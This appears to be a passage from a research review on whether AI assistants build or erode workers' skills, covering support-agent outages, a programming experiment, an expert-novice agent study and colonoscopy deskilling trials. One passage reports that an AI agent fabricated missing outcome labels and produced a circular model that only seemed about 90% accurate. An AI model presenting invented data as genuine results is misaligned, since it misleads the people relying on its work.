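The American support firm never ran such a test, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues used outages of its AI assistant to see how agents worked without suggestions. They relied on the AI company's reports of large outages. In one such outage, on 10 September 2020, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions, normally 30% to 40%, rose to nearly 100%.

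During outages, agents who had had access to the assistant for only a month handled chats not much faster than before they got it, while those with three months' access were faster. The researchers then grouped agents by how many suggestions they had followed in their first month. Those who had followed many were faster during outages than before they had the assistant, but those who had followed few showed no gain, even after long access.

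Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learn by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacts. For example, an agent who doesn't usually recap the conversation might send a suggested recap and find that it helps, which they wouldn't learn if they ignored the suggestion.

This is the best evidence so far that following suggestions at work can build skill, but it has serious limits. Outages were rare and didn't happen at random. Chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before the assistant was introduced, but only 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Taken literally, this would mean that agents were faster without the assistant, but the researchers acknowledge that outages may have coincided with different kinds of chats.

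Chat duration was also the only outcome. An agent can finish sooner because she has learned the answer or because she has stopped looking for a good one, and the researchers couldn't tell at this level whether she had solved the problem. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions. Newcomers followed them more at first, and they had the most left to learn from ordinary experience.

The firm's adherence measure doesn't distinguish copied suggestions from edited ones. Agents who followed many suggestions may have learned by editing them, or by sending them unchanged and remembering what worked.

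The firm's logs might support a better comparison. Some outages affected agents who logged in after a crash but not colleagues who were already working. Comparing the two groups at the same hour would at least mean that they had similar customers.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a short but proper experiment. They hired 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them were therefore new to the skill being tested, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

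The programmers had 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio. Everyone could use the instructions and search the web, and a random half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write the complete solution. Without AI, everyone then took a quiz on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is large by either figure and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

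The gap between programmers with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors. Those without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by working through these errors.

In two early pilots of the experiment on another hiring platform, 35% and then about 25% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched platforms and checked screen recordings. A firm that takes away its own assistant has to watch for this too, since workers can open another chatbot in a browser.

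#### Six ways of using the AI

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the chatbot.

| What the programmer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the AI repeatedly check and fix code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
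| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the 67% average of the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged 33%. Programmers who ask good questions may be better learners, and similar people in the group without AI may have scored well above 67%, so these averages don't show that AI does no harm if people ask questions. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that this part of the study doesn't establish cause, and groups of two to seven people are too small for precise comparisons.

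Measuring how much text people copied would not reveal the most striking difference in the table. The four people who had the AI write everything scored 39%, while the two who did so and then asked about the code scored 86%. Both groups took the AI's code, and their programs could look the same. Padmakumar and colleagues also found developers who handed over much of their work but understood the result, apparently because they were using AI to learn.

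Retyping the AI's code by hand did not seem to teach people more than pasting it. Nine people pasted the code and nine retyped it, and the two groups' quiz scores did not differ notably. The retypers took about as long as people without AI. A firm that disables pasting to help its staff learn may therefore only slow them down.

The quiz came minutes after the task, so it can't show what participants would remember a month later. It also tested whether they learned something new, not whether they lost an ability they already had. Participants got a flat fee and were told to work fast, so they had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job.

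### Experts and novices working with an agent

Programmers in that experiment could read the code they were copying, but many participants in a study by Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, didn't know how to do their task. The researchers watched 20 data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The researchers counted eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on participants' ratings of their own experience and confidence in data science.

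The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions stated this. Working alone, the agent invented the missing answers from the same information it then used to predict them. The model appeared to be about 90% accurate, but it had only recovered the rule the agent used to invent the answers.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Started by pasting the instructions into the agent | 3 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
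| Left the building of the model to the agent | 3 of 8 | 10 of 12 |
| Challenged and redirected the agent's work at review | 4 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Average score for understanding the result | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what information their model used | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Recognised the circular reasoning in their model | 2 | 0 |

"Pasting" here means giving the agent the task, not using a suggestion verbatim. The agent then wrote the work directly into the file, so accepting it required no copying.

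Novices pasted and accepted more often than experts, but the two groups overlapped. Three experts scored zero for understanding, including one who had handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing it. Across all participants, those who stayed more involved understood more but finished less. Two novice designers produced complete reports but scored zero for understanding.

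Asking questions didn't always help. One novice spent the session asking about concepts, built almost nothing, and couldn't recall the details afterwards. This is a reason to be cautious about the high scores of the programmers who asked questions, because those programmers already knew the language and only had to learn a library.

Ma and colleagues also had everyone review a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI. Seventy per cent noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use a certain tool, but nobody noticed that it treated a near-zero correlation as a real negative one. These exercises don't show that the agent affected anyone's skill, because the study had no earlier test for comparison and no group that worked without the agent. Experts would probably have explained the model better however they had used the AI. Ma and colleagues present the findings as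 hypotheses to test.

### Unaided performance in medicine

Doctors who look for polyps in the bowel offer a better chance to study lost skill, because they do the same examination hundreds of times. During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible polyps on the video, and the doctor decides whether to act on each mark.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found one study suggesting that doctors lose skill. Doctors in Poland found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Sánchez treats the drop as a reason to investigate, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients.

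A newer Norwegian trial found no such fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). "Inexperienced" doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and "experienced" doctors had done more. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which each group found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

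| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. These doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 1.03 times their odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The lower end of the second interval corresponds to a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

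The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never had AI. The inexperienced group's last examinations took place about two years into the study on average, and doctors in training might be expected to improve in that time. If so, a result of "no change" could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the group's final figure comes almost entirely from the other four.

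AI may also help when doctors use it early in training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later independent work of six doctors and reported better results for those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, a difference in talent could explain the better results.

These studies compare periods or types of training. The Norwegian results and Sánchez's account of the Polish study don't report how often doctors acted on the AI's marks, so they can't show whether the doctors who followed the most marks lost or gained the most skill. Even that rate would be hard to interpret, because a doctor who sees polyps before the software marks them may follow exactly the same marks as one who waits for marks before looking closely.

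### Learning from examples or losing practice

The strongest evidence that AI can reduce learning comes from randomised experiments lasting about an hour. The evidence that following suggestions teaches people comes mainly from outages at one firm, but it covers months of real work. Both could be right. A support agent sees similar problems every day and learns from the customer whether a reply worked, while a programmer who accepts a finished solution to an unfamiliar problem sees it once and has no reason to find out why it works. The evidence that experts lose existing skills is weaker because it comes from one before-and-after study that a later trial didn't confirm.

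Practice records alone won't settle whether copying builds or erodes skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and looked for a pattern in their practice records that might indicate AI use. Among most users, those who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly. But among newer users who had qualified for a major contest that bans AI, those whose records shifted further towards the pattern tended to do better without AI. Qualifying may have selected for people who used AI to practise more rather than to avoid practice.

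The two accounts do predict different results in a removal test.

| Measurement | If workers learn from good suggestions | If copying costs them practice |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of unaided work, compared with workers who never had the assistant | Higher, especially for novices | Lower |
| Unaided skill of workers randomly given one-click sending, compared with workers who must answer first | About the same | Lower with one-click sending |
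| Unaided work on unfamiliar problems | Improves if they learned the reasoning, but not if they learned only phrases | Worsens, perhaps even if familiar problems still go well |
| Errors caught in faulty drafts | More | Fewer |

The firm should repeat the measurements several weeks after removing the assistant, because workers may need a few days to get used to working alone. It should also score different skills separately. An agent who sends the assistant's drafts for six months might learn to write friendlier apologies but get worse at working out what went wrong with an order, and an average of the two scores could show no change.
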